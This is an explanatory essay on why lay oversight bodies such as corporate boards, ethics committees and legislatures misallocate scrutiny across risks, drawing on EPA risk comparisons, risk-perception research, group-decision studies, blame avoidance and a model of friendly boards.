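# How lay oversight bodies misallocate scrutiny across technical risks

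## What is misallocated scrutiny, and how can anyone tell?

A lay oversight body is a group with formal power to question or stop technical work, most of whose members are not experts in that work. The best-known kinds are corporate boards, research ethics boards and legislative committees. These bodies oversee chemical plants, drug trials, banks, pesticides and, more recently, frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Their members meet for a few hours at a time and face far more issues than they can examine. Scrutiny is the time, questions and follow-up they give to an issue.

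A body misallocates scrutiny when dividing the same effort differently would leave less expected harm, meaning the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. After an accident, somebody usually points out that the body had spent its meetings on something else. Proving that this was a misallocation is harder, because the critic has to show what another use of the time would have achieved.

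### The bodies, their papers and some terms

A company's shareholders elect its directors. In a large listed company, most directors are outsiders who made their careers in management, finance or law. The board hires and fires the chief executive and approves budgets and large investments. It can also ask management for any document and halt a project. Management writes the board pack, the papers directors receive before a meeting.

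In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB), called a research ethics committee in most other countries, must approve research on human subjects before it begins. Many of its members are researchers or clinicians, but at least one comes from outside science and at least one from outside the institution. The members have expertise, but few know the particular method used in the study they are reviewing, and in that sense they are lay. They can demand changes, refuse approval or suspend a study. The investigator seeking approval writes the study plan and the consent form.

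Legislative committees are made up of elected politicians, who call witnesses, request documents (committees of the US Congress can compel both) and amend or hold back bills. They can seldom stop technical work by themselves, since that usually takes a law or a budget vote of the whole legislature. Committee staff write the briefing papers, drawing heavily on material from agencies, companies and interest groups. So all of these overseers learn about a risk largely from people with a stake in how it is perceived.

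Whether someone is "lay" depends on the subject. A retired banker on the board of a chemical company is lay about reactor pressure and expert about the company's debts. A risk is salient when people easily notice or recall it, because of a recent event, a vivid image or public pressure. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* gives the example of West Nile virus, which was widely feared in some areas because it was new and much discussed, while fear of fine particles in the air stayed low compared with what scientists say is the actual risk. A risk is legible when someone without technical knowledge can judge it from a single document, number or event, such as a missing signature on a consent form. A risk is structural when it arises from how a system, an organisation or a set of incentives is arranged, with no single visible fault. For example, a plant runs a structural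 risk if its managers earn bonuses for output and keep postponing maintenance by a week, even if each delay is defensible.

Salience and legibility often occur together, but not always. An explosion is salient even though engineers may take a year to establish its cause, while an unsigned form is legible but easily forgotten. The terms "salient", "legible" and "structural" also don't describe the size of a risk. Some salient risks are grave and some structural ones are trivial, so a body that attends to salient risks is not necessarily making a mistake.

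### Ten hours and two risks

We can judge a division of scrutiny mistaken only if we know what a good one would look like. Suppose a board has ten hours to divide between two risks (the numbers are invented). Without scrutiny, the expected loss is $2m from risk A and $10m from risk B. After h hours of scrutiny, the expected loss in millions is 2 × exp(−0.5h) from A and 10 × exp(−0.1h) from B. A is the smaller risk, but each hour of scrutiny removes a larger share of its expected loss. At first, scrutiny reduces both losses at the same rate, $1m an hour (0.5 × 2 and 0.1 × 10). Returns diminish within the first hour, and faster on A, so a full hour saves $0.79m on A and $0.95m on B.

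A board divides its scrutiny well when one more hour would prevent the same expected harm wherever the board spent it. If the next hour would prevent more harm on B than on A, the board should move time from A to B until the difference disappears. An issue gets no time if even its first hour would prevent less expected harm than an hour spent elsewhere. Here the condition is exp(−0.5a) = exp(−0.1b), where a and b are the hours on each risk and add up to ten. That gives 0.5a = 0.1(10 − a), so a is about 1.7 hours and b about 8.3.

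| Hours on A | Hours on B | Expected loss left ($m) | Saving rate on A at that point ($m an hour) | Saving rate on B at that point ($m an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5.7 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 1.7 | 8.3 | 5.2 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.2 | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 2 | 8.2 | 0.02 | 0.82 |

The board's mistake is staying on A after the easy gains are gone. With eight hours on A and two on B, it leaves $3m more expected loss than the best split would, and each further minute on A prevents almost nothing. A board that ignored A altogether would also do worse than the best split.

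The size of a risk does not determine how much time it deserves, either. If both starting losses stay the same but scrutiny of B works a tenth as fast, with 0.01 in place of 0.1, the best split is about 4.7 hours on A and 5.3 on B, even though B is still five times the size of A. Claiming that a board neglected a risk therefore requires an estimate of how large the risk was and an estimate of how much the board's attention would have reduced it, and the second is usually harder to get.

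The smooth curves also make the rule look somewhat better than it is. Lay members may need two or three hours on a technical subject before they can ask a useful question. In that case the first hour prevents nothing, so a board that compared only the next hour on each issue would never start on that subject. It would have to compare whole blocks of time.

### Measures for real cases

Nobody has such curves for a real board, so in practice people rely on what the law requires the board to cover, how experts rank the risks, or what later went wrong.

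Legal criteria have the advantage of being set in advance, and anyone can check whether a body went through them. But a body can go through every item without giving each the right amount of time, and the list may well omit something that matters. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) illustrates both problems, although it is an expert agency and the lay body here is Congress, which writes its statutes. In *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (1987), Morgenstern, the agency's director of policy analysis, counted nine major statutes. EPA did not have enough money to meet all their goals, and the statutes gave no guidance on what to drop. GAO, the audit office of Congress, likewise found that EPA had little freedom to set priorities by risk, because each law came with its own philosophy and standards. A legal list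 can also preserve the concerns that were most visible when it was written. According to *Reducing Risk* (1990), a report by EPA's outside scientific advisers, Congress passed a new law for each new problem, usually once the damage had become readily apparent, as with smog over cities, streams without fish and fewer bald eagles.

Expert rankings allow comparison between issues that no single law covers, but they depend on which experts one asks and what one asks them. In *Risk Perceptions*, Ann Bostrom (1997) points out that experts who agree on every probability and every harm can still rank risks differently if some look at the worst outcome and others at the average loss. She also cites a survey in which life scientists judged nuclear power and radioactive waste riskier than other scientists did, and university scientists saw more risk in them than scientists who worked as business consultants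 did. In her view, such rankings still rest, ideally, on specialised knowledge that lay people do not have and could not easily get, which seems a fair reason to prefer them to guesswork.

Later disasters are probably the most misleading evidence of misallocated scrutiny, although they look like the strongest. Suppose the $10m of expected loss from risk B is a 1 in 100 chance of losing $1bn. The best split of the ten hours cuts that chance to about 1 in 230, and the poor one, with eight hours on A, cuts it to about 1 in 120. Under either split, the most likely result by far is that nothing happens. If the loss does occur under the best split, an inquiry will still find that the directors spent part of their time on a smaller risk. One outcome is therefore very weak evidence of how well the board divided its time, and a disaster that scrutiny prevented leaves no record to weigh against the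 disasters that happened.

Hindsight bias makes this worse, because people who know how something turned out overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told some people how a historical episode ended and left others uninformed. Those who knew the ending gave it a higher probability, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. A critic who reads old minutes after an explosion is in the same position as the people who knew the ending. The critic easily notices the warning about the explosion and overlooks the warnings about things that never happened. It is fairer to judge the members by what they could have known at the time, including the other matters that needed their attention in the same meeting.

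### Unfinished Business

Before 1987, nobody at EPA had systematically compared the problems the agency dealt with. Its administrator, Lee Thomas, commissioned a study to do so, which EPA published as *Unfinished Business* (1987). Campaigners later used the study to argue for requiring cost-benefit analysis of all environmental protections, and it is still a natural starting point for anyone who suspects that public institutions focus on the wrong problems.

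About 75 career managers and experts worked on it for some nine months. According to Morgenstern, they divided the field into 31 problem areas and ranked these separately for cancer, other health effects, ecosystem damage and damage to "welfare", such as corroded materials and poor visibility. They did not combine the four rankings. They considered only the risk that remained under existing controls, and deliberately left out how controllable a risk was, what benefits came with it, what the law required, and whether people had taken it on voluntarily or shared it fairly.

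Much of the ranking relied on judgement. The experts had reasonable data on some 30 hazardous air pollutants, for instance, but little or none on hundreds or perhaps thousands of other candidates. They had to guess whether those 30 were the worst or just the ones with data. Many of the scientists found this disturbing at first, but by the end the participants said they were confident of the relative order.

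In EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987), Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, compared the results with Roper Organization opinion polls. Morgenstern compared the same results with the agency's own effort. Some of the differences are large.

| Problem | Experts' ranking of remaining risk | Public concern | EPA effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium to low | High | High |
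| Indoor air pollution, including radon | High for health | Low | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | Low | Low |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | Medium | Low |
| Pesticide residues on food | High or medium throughout | Medium | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare | Low | Low |

The agency's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched its own experts' view of the risks. This matters for lay oversight because Congress largely set those priorities through statutes and budgets. The match does not seem limited to environmental issues. Carpenter (2025), in *Heuristic Agenda Closure in Administrative Government*, cites earlier research that found a close fit over time between Congress's priorities and the public's.

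Morgenstern gave two reasons not to read the table as a list of mistakes. First, some risks ranked low because the agency worked hard on them. Industrial and municipal pollution of rivers was one, and the risk might return if the effort stopped. He did not think this explained hazardous waste, where current risks looked low even without a long history of spending. Second, the study compared only the sizes of problems. Without knowing how much effort would reduce each one, he wrote, nobody could be certain that moving money to the high-risk areas would be an improvement.

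He still suspected that it would, for reasons that fit the ten-hour example. The first actions in any programme tend to be the most cost-effective, and in a high-risk area that has had hardly any attention, even research and public education are likely to be worthwhile. This argument from diminishing returns has no measurements behind it. It is plausible for radon but less obviously so for global warming, where the first few million dollars from one agency might achieve very little. The scientific advisers who reviewed the study three years later shared the benchmark's emphasis. The first recommendation of EPA's *Reducing Risk* was to target the greatest opportunities to reduce risk, and the advisers thought the 1987 rankings were valuable less for their accuracy than because the agency had begun to compare risks at all.

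Summaries of the rankings disagree about at least one of the study's better-known hazards, accidental releases of toxic chemicals. Morgenstern lists them among the areas of relatively high risk and low effort, while Allen, his associate director, writing in EPA Journal, puts them among the mixed, medium or low risks. Both were summarising the same study in the same year. Anyone who uses an expert ranking to argue that a board has neglected a risk should probably do so only when there is a large gap between the risk's rank and the scrutiny it receives.

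### Are lay people wrong, or do they want something else?

Allen also wrote that the experts and the public had been answering somewhat different questions. The task force counted harm across the whole country, and relatively few people live near a hazardous waste site. The public seems to have known this. In the Roper polls, 76 percent called chemical waste disposal a most serious problem, but only 16 percent thought toxic waste was near enough to their own homes to threaten their health. They had not obviously misjudged their own danger, and may have been objecting to companies leaving toxic waste near anyone's home.

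The psychologist Paul Slovic built a research programme on that possibility and summarised it for scientists and officials in *Perception of risk* (1987). He and his colleagues asked people to rate as many as 90 hazards on seven-point scales for how much they dreaded each one, whether it might kill many people at once, whether those exposed had chosen it or could control it, whether the burden fell fairly, whether it was new, and whether it threatened future generations. Hazards that scored badly on these scales tended to be the ones people called risky, even when they were not expected to kill more people. Slovic concluded that lay people have a richer idea of risk than experts, who mostly count deaths, and that each side should respect the other's insights.

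Slovic also found factual errors in people's judgments of risk. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001), a review of his collected essays, uses these errors to argue against him. In one study, researchers told people how many Americans died in motor accidents each year, then about 50,000, and asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. Their guesses were too high for tornadoes, botulism and homicide, and too low for stroke, asthma and diabetes. They also believed that homicide killed more people than suicide, when the reverse was true. Differences in values can't justify these answers, because the questions were factual. People made these mistakes because vivid deaths come to mind more easily.

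Sunstein, a legal scholar, suspects that much of the supposed richer rationality is error of this sort. Slovic's subjects did not bring up dread or fairness unprompted; the researchers supplied the scales. People who already think a hazard kills many may then mark it down on every scale offered, so the ratings would be a result of their fear rather than an explanation for it. Some of the rankings also don't fit the theory well. Smoking ranked ninth of the 90 hazards and marijuana 85th, though it is not clear that smoking is less voluntary or less fair. Pesticides ranked seventh and X-rays 30th. Sunstein finds a simpler explanation in the work of Howard Margolis, which is that people see the benefits of an X-ray but not those of a pesticide. Margolis's best example is the removal of asbestos from New York schools. Parents demanded it, even though experts thought the risk was small, but changed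 their minds when they learned that the schools would have to close for weeks. If they had been defending a settled view about imposed risk, a few weeks of inconvenience should not have changed it so quickly.

If lay fears are mostly mistakes, it makes sense to give experts more say. Breyer (1995), in *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, first published in 1993, proposed an independent agency with enough prestige and authority to set priorities across all health risks. Zubler's (1994) review repeats the book's most striking cases. At a waste dump in New Hampshire, an extra $9.3m went on making the soil safe for a child to eat on 245 days a year instead of 70, although the site was a swamp and no children ate soil there. Across government, a rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 for each life it saved, while a rule on hazardous waste disposal cost $4.2bn, or 42,000 times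 as much. This is the same kind of misallocation as the ten-hour board's, measured in dollars instead of hours.

At Breyer's confirmation hearing in 1994, Senator Joseph Biden called this sort of thinking presumptuous and elitist. In a passage that Sunstein quotes, Biden said Americans know that coal dust kills more people than nuclear reactions do, but fear the reactor more anyway. On his account, the public knows the facts and has made a choice. Kristin Shrader-Frechette, a philosopher of science, made the same point in *Risk and Reason*, her review of a later Sunstein book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Sunstein had called it irrational to demand money to combat industrial toxins while asking for no public programmes on diet and exercise. She answered that people have a right to choose what they eat, but polluters have no right to impose their waste on others merely because it does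 less damage than a bad diet. She thinks cost-benefit analysis is necessary but not sufficient, because it leaves out who consented and who is responsible.

Shrader-Frechette also doubts that experts know the facts as well as Sunstein assumes. When probabilities come from models rather than counts of actual cases, she writes, the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 10,000 or more, and trained experts are as prone to overconfidence as anyone else. This objection seems strong for untested chemicals and technologies without a track record, but weak for asthma and stroke, where it has been possible to count deaths for a century. Frontier AI looks more like the untested chemicals, which suggests caution about treating any expert ranking of AI risks as the correct answer when judging a board's priorities, though this is an inference from the environmental debate.

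In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) argue that facts and values do not separate cleanly, which makes it hard to leave facts to experts and values to overseers. They say people tend to form beliefs about danger that fit their cultural outlook, and that this tendency helps to explain why experts disagree among themselves. Sunstein (2006) replied in *Misfearing* that people fear things that are not dangerous and neglect things that are because human reasoning is limited, and that these errors do serious damage. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) held that lawmakers should not dismiss culturally shaped perceptions of risk as simple mistakes. Both sides are partly right. A person's values may well explain why he believes that a chemical causes cancer, but they do not determine whether it does, and if the belief is false, a regulator who acts on it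 will protect nobody.

A useful way to judge an oversight body is to ask what would change its members' minds. If a director wants more time spent on risk A because she thinks it kills hundreds of people a year, and it actually kills three, learning the correct figure should change her mind. If it does not, and she says that those three people never agreed to the danger, she is making a value judgment that an expert on the hazard has no special standing to overrule.

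Suppose the directors in the ten-hour example count a dollar of loss from A as three dollars, because A falls on people who did not choose it. The best split then gives A about 3.5 hours, up from 1.7. To justify eight hours on A, they would have to count each dollar lost to A as worth about 45 lost to B. Some directors might defend a ratio of three to one on grounds of consent or fairness, but a board that spends its time as though the ratio were 45 to one has more likely got a fact wrong or never made the comparison.

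## Why do non-experts dwell on what is vivid and easy to read?

A board that spends eight of its ten hours on the smaller risk may have got a fact wrong, or its members may know the facts and have other reasons to spend their time that way. Researchers have proposed at least six causes, some in how individuals think and others in how meetings, careers and reporting lines work. Distinguishing these causes matters because addressing one often does nothing about another.

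### Memorable events and public alarm

People seldom count when they judge how common something is. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) proposed that they go by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut it called the availability heuristic. This usually works, since common things are easier to recall than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency makes the examples memorable.

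In one experiment, people listened to a recording of 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of 99 listeners, 80 wrongly thought that the sex with the famous names was in the majority. Other listeners, who had to write down the names they remembered, recalled about 12 of the famous ones and 8 of the rest, which fits the explanation that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In another experiment, 105 of 152 people judged that most of the letters K, L, N, R and V appear more often at the start of a word than in third place. All five are more common in third place, but words are much easier to think of by their first letter. Paying people for accuracy made no difference, so laziness does not seem to be the problem.

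Availability predicts that an oversight body will scrutinize a risk most after an accident and less as the memory fades, however the risk itself changes. Harms that have never occurred should get very little scrutiny, because there is nothing to recall. Applying experiments on lists of names to oversight bodies is an inference, though Slovic's subjects made the same kind of mistake about real causes of death. Telling overseers to be more cautious would not help much. In *Precautions against What?* (2005), Sunstein points out that there are risks on all sides, so nobody can take precautions against all of them, and availability often determines which ones people guard against.

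Individual memory does not explain why a whole legislature becomes alarmed about the same thing in the same month. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how alarm spreads from person to person. People who know little about a hazard take others' concern as evidence that it is serious. Those who have doubts keep quiet or join in to avoid disapproval. Each person who speaks up makes the hazard easier to recall, which convinces more people. This can happen without anyone being foolish, since a person with little information often does well to consider what others believe.

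Their main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in New York State where a chemical company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste. The local government later built a neighbourhood there. In 1978, after frightening stories in the local newspaper, a resident named Lois Gibbs organised a campaign, and the state's health commissioner declared an emergency. The governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families. Some scientists soon signalled that others were exaggerating the danger, but anyone who questioned the alarming health data risked being called an accessory to a cover-up. In 1980 the governor's own expert panel endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but this had no noticeable influence on events. President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families that May. Congress passed the Superfund law for cleaning up waste sites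 later that year and had allocated $13.6bn by 1994. This history probably explains much of the gap between experts and the public over hazardous waste in EPA's 1987 comparison.

Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody had proved a significant risk to the residents. That was their reading of the health studies in 1999, and the cascade could have unfolded the same way if the danger had been serious. They also chose their three cases as examples of costly errors, so we cannot use them to estimate how often cascades mislead. They accept that such campaigns often do good by forcing attention onto long-neglected problems. In a footnote, they admit that opening with a dramatic story exploits their readers' reliance on availability.

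### Numbers without a yardstick

Board members can give very different amounts of attention to a missing signature and a failure rate on the same page of a board pack, even if neither is vivid. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) offers an explanation. Hsee asked 116 students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary, either one with 10,000 entries that looked like new or one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the new-looking one and $20 for the torn one, while students who saw both offered $19 and $27, according to Read the Sequences, a collection of essays on reasoning. People can tell that a torn cover is bad without a comparison, but few know whether 20,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they see one with half as many.

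The difference between the two separate prices was only marginally significant in that experiment. The effect was clearer in *Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998), where one option contained strictly more of what the buyer wanted.

| Option | Price when seen alone | Price when seen side by side |
|---|---|---|
| 7 oz of ice cream, overflowing a 5 oz cup | $2.26 | $1.56 |
| 8 oz of ice cream in a 10 oz cup | $1.66 | $1.85 |
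| 24 pieces of dinnerware, all intact | $32.69 | $29.70 |
| 40 pieces of dinnerware, 31 intact, including the same 24 | $23.25 | $32.03 |

Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated these experiments with 403 people in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*. People who saw one option at a time still valued the smaller one more, by 0.32 standard deviations for the ice cream and 0.76 for the dinnerware, compared with 0.74 and 0.97 in the original experiments. The reversal when people saw both options was weaker, and for the dinnerware it was close to zero. The error in judging options alone therefore seems reliable, but showing both options together may correct it less reliably than the original prices suggest.

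How much a number affects a judgment also depends on what the judge already knows. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (1999), Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues had students rate a university applicant from 0 to 10 based on an unfamiliar exam. Without information about the usual scores, students gave an applicant with 1,100 points an average rating of 5.1 and one with 1,400 points a 5.8. Telling students that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400 made the numbers informative, and the average ratings became 3.0 and 8.3.

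Suppose a director reads that a plant's relief valves failed 3 of 200 tests. If she does not know the normal failure rate, 30 failures would probably worry her only a little more than 3, judging by the exam ratings, though nobody ran that experiment on directors. An unsigned consent form is legible because she can judge it without such background. If this is what makes an issue legible, lay overseers will react to breaches of simple rules and hardly at all to quantities, however important. An experiment on voting that Hsee and colleagues describe shows the same pattern. People who compared two candidates for Congress chose one who would bring 5,000 jobs but had a misdemeanour conviction over one who would bring 1,000 and had a clean record. People who rated the candidates separately preferred the one with the clean record.

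### The reactor and the bicycle shed

The best-known account of misallocated scrutiny is a joke from *Parkinson's Law* (1957), in which the naval historian C. Northcote Parkinson imagined a finance committee meeting. In the retelling on Faster Than Normal, a website on business thinking, the members approve a £10m nuclear reactor in two and a half minutes because none of them understands it well enough to contribute. They then discuss a £350 bicycle shed for 45 minutes and a £21 coffee budget for more than an hour. Parkinson's law of triviality, as quoted on John D. Cook's blog, is that the time a committee spends on an item is inversely proportional to the money involved.

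Wikipedia's *Law of triviality* describes Parkinson's book as a spoof of management, and the law doesn't fit even his own figures. If discussion time were strictly inversely proportional to cost and the shed took 45 minutes, the reactor would take about a tenth of a second and the coffee twelve and a half hours. Programmers took up the term "bike-shedding" after 1999 for arguments over trivial details, but its use shows only that people recognise the story. Published tests of the law on the agendas of real committees are hard to find.

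The mechanism behind the joke is still plausible, and it differs from evaluability. A member may know that the reactor matters more but have nothing to say about it, and asking a basic question in front of colleagues is embarrassing. Members therefore discuss whatever most of them can talk about. A proper test would record the minutes spent on each item and rate separately its stakes and how well the members understood it. If Parkinson was right about the mechanism, difficult items should get less time than easy ones with the same stakes, and small items should not get more time than large ones that are equally easy.

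Even a positive result would not prove that committees should spend more time on reactors. An extra hour prevents no harm if nobody present can ask a useful question. Two and a half minutes may then be enough to confirm that competent engineers have checked the design, though spending 45 minutes on the shed is harder to justify.

### What everyone in the room already knows

Oversight bodies meet as groups partly because members know different things, but groups are poor at using that knowledge. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of four students choose the best of three candidates for student president. In some groups, every member read all the information. In others, every member knew the weaker candidates' advantages, but the facts favouring the best candidate were divided among them. Each person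 saw only a few of these facts, although the group together had them all. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Of the fully informed groups, 83 percent chose the best candidate, compared with under a quarter of those with divided information.

A board could end up in the same position. For example, four directors considering a plant expansion might all know three good reasons to go ahead, while each also knows one warning sign that the others do not. One has heard about postponed maintenance, another about engineers leaving, a third about alarms that operators switch off, and the fourth about a supplier cutting corners. Each director sees three reasons for the expansion and one against, and the board will learn that there are four against only if all of them speak up.

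Group discussion favors facts that everyone already knows. Suppose each of eight directors independently has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any particular fact he knows. A fact known to only one of them comes up 30 percent of the time, while a fact known to all eight comes up about 94 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁸). Adding members who all read the same board pack makes the imbalance worse. This particularly affects structural risks, which tend to show up as small signs in different places, whereas everyone has heard about last month's explosion.

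In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies from 25 years of research on hidden profiles, tasks in which experimenters give the decisive facts to only some members of a group. Groups mentioned far more shared facts than unshared ones, a difference of about two standard deviations, and were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups with full information. Those are very large effects for social psychology. The effect on a real board's decisions is probably smaller, because what only one director knows is often unimportant and most groups in the studies were strangers meeting once.

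Assigning someone to argue the other side seems to help. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but they also had more personal conflict. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit shrinks when the decisive facts are better hidden.

### Blame

Overseers have careers and reputations to protect, and people usually forgive them for missing a danger nobody had heard of, but are much less forgiving if it was in the newspapers. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. The governor faced this pressure at Love Canal, where residents shouted at him that he was murdering their children. He was in the middle of an election and had little to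 gain from getting the toxicology right. Kuran and Sunstein note that other officials either echoed the health commissioner's alarm or stayed silent.

Expecting blame can change how a board divides its time. In the ten-hour example, suppose the directors expect to be blamed for every dollar lost on risk A, which is in the news, but for only one dollar in ten lost on the obscure risk B. If they want to minimise blame, they will spend about 5.5 hours on A, although spending 1.7 would prevent the most harm. This raises expected losses by about $1.3m. The directors may judge the size of both risks accurately, knowing that B is five times larger, and still choose this split because it minimises their blame.

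Blame also affects how a body uses the time it gives to an issue. A member who wants protection from blame needs a record of having asked, so a short question about a topical danger may serve as well as a thorough inquiry. Boards may add whole agenda items to protect themselves (defensive agenda-setting), and legislators may use hearings to display anger. If so, topical issues should attract a lot of visible activity but little follow-up. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for availability or hidden profiles, because sincere and self-protective overseers often behave alike. At Love Canal, for example, the governor may simply have believed the residents.

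### Overseers who depend on the overseen

The people who inform overseers can leave out or bury a warning without lying. They can also report a failure rate without the normal rate beside it, which may hide a problem just as well if evaluability works in boardrooms as it does in experiments. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) uses a mathematical model to show how the natural response, a tougher board, can backfire.

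The chief executive in the model knows which set of projects is worth considering, and he can tell the board or keep it to himself. The board has time to investigate only one set, so unless it knows which one to investigate, it learns nothing useful. If it does know, it can work out which project is best for shareholders. The board then decides how hard to monitor, meaning how likely it is to take the decision away from him. If it does not take over, it gives him advice and he chooses. He likes good advice, but he wants a somewhat different project from the one shareholders want, and he hates losing control.

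Let *g* be the distance between the project he wants and the one shareholders want, and let *I* be the board's independence, from 0 to 1. More independent boards find it easier to overrule him. Let *s* be the uncertainty about the best project that remains after he has heard an informed board's advice. The board then takes over with probability *I* × *g*² if he has told it nothing, and *I* × (*s* + *g*²) if he has told it what he knows. Sharing information therefore raises his chance of being overruled by *I* × *s*. He will share only if

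(*m* − *s*) + *I* × *s* × (*s* − *b*) ≥ 0,

where *m* is the uncertainty without useful advice and *b* is the value he puts on staying in control. The first bracket is his gain from better advice. The rest combines a small benefit (if the board does overrule him, at least it will choose well) with the cost of losing control. When he values control enough, the second part is negative and grows with the board's independence. Beyond a certain level of independence, he tells the board nothing.

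Some invented numbers illustrate this. If *g* is 1/12, the model's formulas give 1/12 for *m* and 1/36 for *s*, so an informed board is five times as likely to overrule him as an uninformed one. If *b* is 4, he stops sharing information once the board's independence passes about 0.5. If the board has no other way to learn what he knows, shareholders would do better to elect a half-independent board that he shares information with than a fully independent board that he doesn't, because their expected loss is 0.034 with the first and 0.090 with the second, in the model's units.

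Friendly boards are not always best in the model. A chief executive who cares little about control will confide even in a fully independent board. His silence also does less damage if the board often discovers the facts without him. Adams and Ferreira also consider separating the advising and monitoring roles, as some European countries do with separate management and supervisory boards. The executive can then talk freely to his advisers, provided they do not pass everything on to the monitors.

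This argument is theoretical. Adams and Ferreira acknowledge that it would be difficult to test how much managers share with their boards, and they assume that no contract can force disclosure. Their model is about choosing investments, so applying it to safety is an inference. A plant manager who expects directors to take over whenever they hear bad news has a similar reason to withhold it, but unlike the managers in the model, he may go to prison for hiding a serious hazard. A legislative committee that can compel documents is in a better position than the model's board, provided it knows which documents to ask for.

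### Would experts do any better?

Evaluability and triviality depend most clearly on ignorance of the subject. A process engineer knows whether 3 failed valve tests in 200 is normal, and she can discuss the reactor. Hsee suspects that people in the ice cream trade would not have overvalued the overflowing cup, though he did not test any. The engineer's advantage is also limited to her own subject, so she is still a layperson when she reviews the pension fund.

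Availability bias is harder to train away. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study in which six editors of a student publication judged whether pairs of letters from their own writing came from the beginnings or the ends of words. All six leaned towards the beginnings, although they worked with words every day. Expert agencies can be biased too. The economists Viscusi and Gayer collect examples of government policies that suffer from behavioural and political biases. Experts may recall different events from those lay people recall, such as a famous accident in their own field, and still judge frequency no better.

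Expertise should help even less with hidden profiles and blame. A board's only engineer holds the kind of unshared knowledge that groups tend to neglect, unless the others defer to her. If she expects the press to attack her over the topical risk, she has the same reason as her colleagues to spend time on it. Expertise could either ease or worsen the problem of dependence on management. An expert is more likely to find things out without management's help, but in the model a better-informed board also intervenes more, which is what the chief executive feared.

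| Cause | Would subject expertise remove it? | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Only partly | Show how often each kind of harm occurs, next to recent events |
| Evaluability | Largely, within the expert's field | Give normal ranges and comparisons with every figure |
| Triviality | Largely, within the expert's field | Explain difficult items in advance and limit time on easy ones |
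| Hidden profiles | No | Collect each member's facts and worries before discussion |
| Blame | No | Set time aside in advance and judge members on how they divided it |
| Dependence | Partly | Open other sources of information, or separate advisers from monitors |

These remedies can interfere with each other. Holding directors responsible for structural failures might correct the imbalance in blame, but it would also make them more willing to intervene, and managers might then tell them less. Including normal ranges in the board pack is of little use if management chooses the ranges that make its results look good.

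If a chair suspects that her board spends too long on risk A and too little on risk B, she can learn something about the cause from how members respond to new information. If they spend more time on B after seeing how often each harm occurs, they had probably been relying on memory. If they do so after one member describes a problem the others had never heard of, members had not been sharing what they knew. If they already agree that B is larger but still want to spend the afternoon on A, another briefing paper is unlikely to help, and she should ask what they expect to happen to them if A goes wrong.

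## What do corporate boards examine, and what do they miss?

Companies rarely let researchers into the boardroom, so most studies infer what directors do from public facts, such as board size and how often boards dismiss a chief executive. A few researchers have obtained transcripts or minutes of meetings. None set out to study safety, but their work gives a rough idea of what directors discuss and when they press harder.

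### Records of real meetings

In *Commanding Board of Director Attention* (2010), Christopher Tuggle and colleagues coded transcripts of board meetings at 178 listed companies to measure how much of the discussion went to monitoring management. Boards monitored more when a company's results had worsened compared with its own past, and less when they had improved. This makes sense if bad results are a sign of bad management, but it works poorly for structural risks, because the decisions that create them often improve results first. Postponing maintenance at a plant, for example, lowers costs and raises profits, perhaps for years, and a board that monitors less when profits rise will ask fewer questions during those years. That last point is an inference, since the study did not look at accidents.

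*What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) gives the most detailed count of what boards discuss. It draws on a year of uncensored minutes from each of eleven Israeli companies, nine of them wholly owned by the state. Schwartz-Ziv sorted 2,459 items from 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings into 23 subjects, which fall into five groups.

| Subject | Share of all items | Items on which directors asked for more information | Votes that departed from the chief executive's proposal |
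|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and contracts | 28% | 18% | 2.0% |
| Business | 24% | 11% | 1.0% |
| Personnel and benefits | 19% | 9% | 4.5% |
| Finance | 15% | 13% | 4.5% |
| Formalities | 15% | 0% | 0.6% |

Only 15 of the 2,459 items were about strategy, while directors approved the minutes of an earlier meeting 191 times and chose a meeting chair 38 times. In 99 percent of decisions, management offered them a single option. They departed from the chief executive's proposal in 2.5 percent of votes, and did so more than four times as often on finance, pay and benefits as on the business itself. One possible explanation is that directors find a leased car easier to judge than a joint venture, but they may also regard business decisions as the chief executive's job. The percentages rest on a handful of votes in each group.

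Some disagreement also doesn't appear in the votes. At two of the companies, the directors wanted large cuts to the annual budget. One board got them, but at the other, the chief executive said he saw the demand as close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved his budget.

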